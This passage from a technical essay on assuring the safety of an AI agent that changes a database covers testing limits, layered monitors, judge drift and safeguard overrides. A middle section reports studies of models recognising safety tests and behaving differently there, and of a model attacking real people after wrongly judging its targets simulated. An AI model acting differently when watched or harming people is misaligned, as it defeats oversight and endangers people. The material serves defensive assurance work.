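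The database as a whole would also be unlikely to pass a test of this kind, even though the design meets its target on the original figures. A test with 4,603 harmful proposals would produce two or three losses on average, with only about an 8% chance of none. It would take 46 years for that many harmful proposals to occur in service. The owners therefore have to test the parts separately and combine the results in the fault tree, so they also depend on the tree being complete.

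Testing alone cannot show that a system meets very low failure targets. Littlewood and Rushby consider statistical testing feasible down to a failure probability of about one in 10,000, which takes about 46,000 demands. To support the aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours with 99% confidence, engineers would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which would take more than 500 years even with 1,000 copies running at once. Claims at this level have to rest on the structure of the system and on proofs about its simplest parts, so any doubt about independence weakens the claims too.

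### Tests that resemble real use

The arithmetic assumes that test demands occur with the same frequencies as those in service and that the testers recognise every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood stress that the two sets of demands must match exactly, because a single difference can invalidate the result. For example, some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The records from past use may not contain that combination. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, however long it ran without trouble before.

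Ladkin and Littlewood also consider a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, far more than SIL 3 would require. Those hours count as evidence only if the new application gives the system the same pattern of inputs, including their relative timing. They can't see how anyone could show this in practice.

For the database, 4,603 versions of one forbidden command would be little better than a single test. The owners need a mix of tests that reflects what the agent proposes, and a new mix when the agent's work changes.

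### AI components that recognise a test

Even when the proposals are identical in testing and service, test results can fail to represent service if an AI component behaves differently when it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

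In 96% of runs in one of the Institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that awareness of being tested rose in Chinese models from almost nothing to nearly the American level within a few months.

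A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which an AI judge looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that linked test awareness to a concrete choice. The judge found them in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic's report gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

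A safety test can make a model look either more or less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

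Suppose a judge misses one in 100 harmful proposals in real use but none when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of the test cases. Only about 230 of the 4,603 cases then provide evidence about real use. The judge would have about a 10% chance of passing the whole test, even though its true miss rate is ten times the limit. If it recognised every test case, it would always pass.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour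 in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

The layered design avoids part of this problem, because the rule check and the gate follow fixed rules and can't recognise a test unless someone has programmed them to. The owners can test them with a script in place of the agent, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. The judge is harder to test. The owners can take test cases from real proposals, remove anything that marks them as tests, and mix them into the judge's ordinary work, with the gate set to discard them whatever the verdict. They should then compare the judge's miss rate on these cases with the misses the auditor finds in service. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly combines fixed tests with monitoring in use and adversarial audits, because each has limits.

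### Changes after the tests

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. Afterwards, suppliers replace models, engineers edit rules and switch off safeguards for maintenance, and reviewers stop paying attention to alarms. The owners need to record each kind of change and agree on which events will require them to revisit the analysis.

| Change | Record to keep | What should trigger a new analysis |
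|---|---|---|
| A supplier replaces the judge's model | The version that answered each call, with the prompt and settings | An unapproved version answers, or results on a stored set of cases shift by more than a set amount |
| Somebody edits a rule | The old and new text, the author, the reason, and the results on the stored cases | A harmful case that the monitors used to block gets through, or the edit permits a new kind of action |
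| Engineers switch off a safeguard | Who approved it, when it started, when it expires, what replaces it, and a test showing that it works again | It stays off past its expiry time, or two safeguards are off together |
| Reviewers ignore alarms | Each alarm, the decision, the time it took, and whether it was right | A reviewer releases a harmful test case, or decisions become too quick for anyone to have read the proposal |

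A judge may run on a different model version from the one named in its settings, as Yang found with one of the judges in the gate study. Versions can differ greatly in how many harmful actions they miss. In Yang's main collection, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a repeat run. If the database's judge got worse by the same factor, it would miss 45% of harmful proposals, and the chance of a lasting loss would rise to about 0.0023. Running twenty stored harmful cases through the judge each day would soon reveal such a change, because the expected number of daily misses would rise from two to nine.

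The record should include the prompt and settings as well as the version number, because the same version doesn't always perform the same way. Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and on 76 in another, where the working conditions were different. The gate can also treat a verdict from an unapproved version as a missing answer, which blocks the change until somebody has tested the new version.

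Temporary overrides use up the safety margin quickly. While the rule check is off and the gate accepts the judge's verdict alone, the chance of a lasting loss is about 0.005 per harmful proposal, nine times the usual figure. If the monitors otherwise fail independently, the owners could leave the rule check off for about 36 days a year and still meet their target on average, but with a beta factor of 0.1 they could leave it off for less than four. An override should therefore expire automatically, so that the rule check comes back on even if everyone forgets about it.

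Alarms lose their effect when most of them are false. Suppose the monitors block 1% of the agent's 100,000 legitimate proposals a year. That makes 1,000 false alarms and about 99 correct ones, so a reviewer will find about ten of every eleven blocked proposals harmless. If the reviewer can release blocked proposals and out of habit approves half of the harmful ones, about half of all harmful proposals will reach the database. The owners could then expect two or three lasting losses a year instead of one in 18 years. Both monitors would still pass every test, because the fault is in how the reviewer handles their alarms.

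The auditor's findings provide a check on all of these changes. On the original figures, about one harmful change a year should reach the database. If the auditor finds three in one quarter, the owners shouldn't be reassured by having undone them all. The chance of seeing that many is only about 0.3% if the figures are right, so it is much more likely that a safeguard has stopped working, the agent has begun proposing harmful changes more often, or somebody has opened a bypass.

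The owners also have to decide what the system may do during the new analysis. After the incident in July, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while the tests run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. The database's owners could similarly allow small, reversible changes and block deletions until they find the cause.
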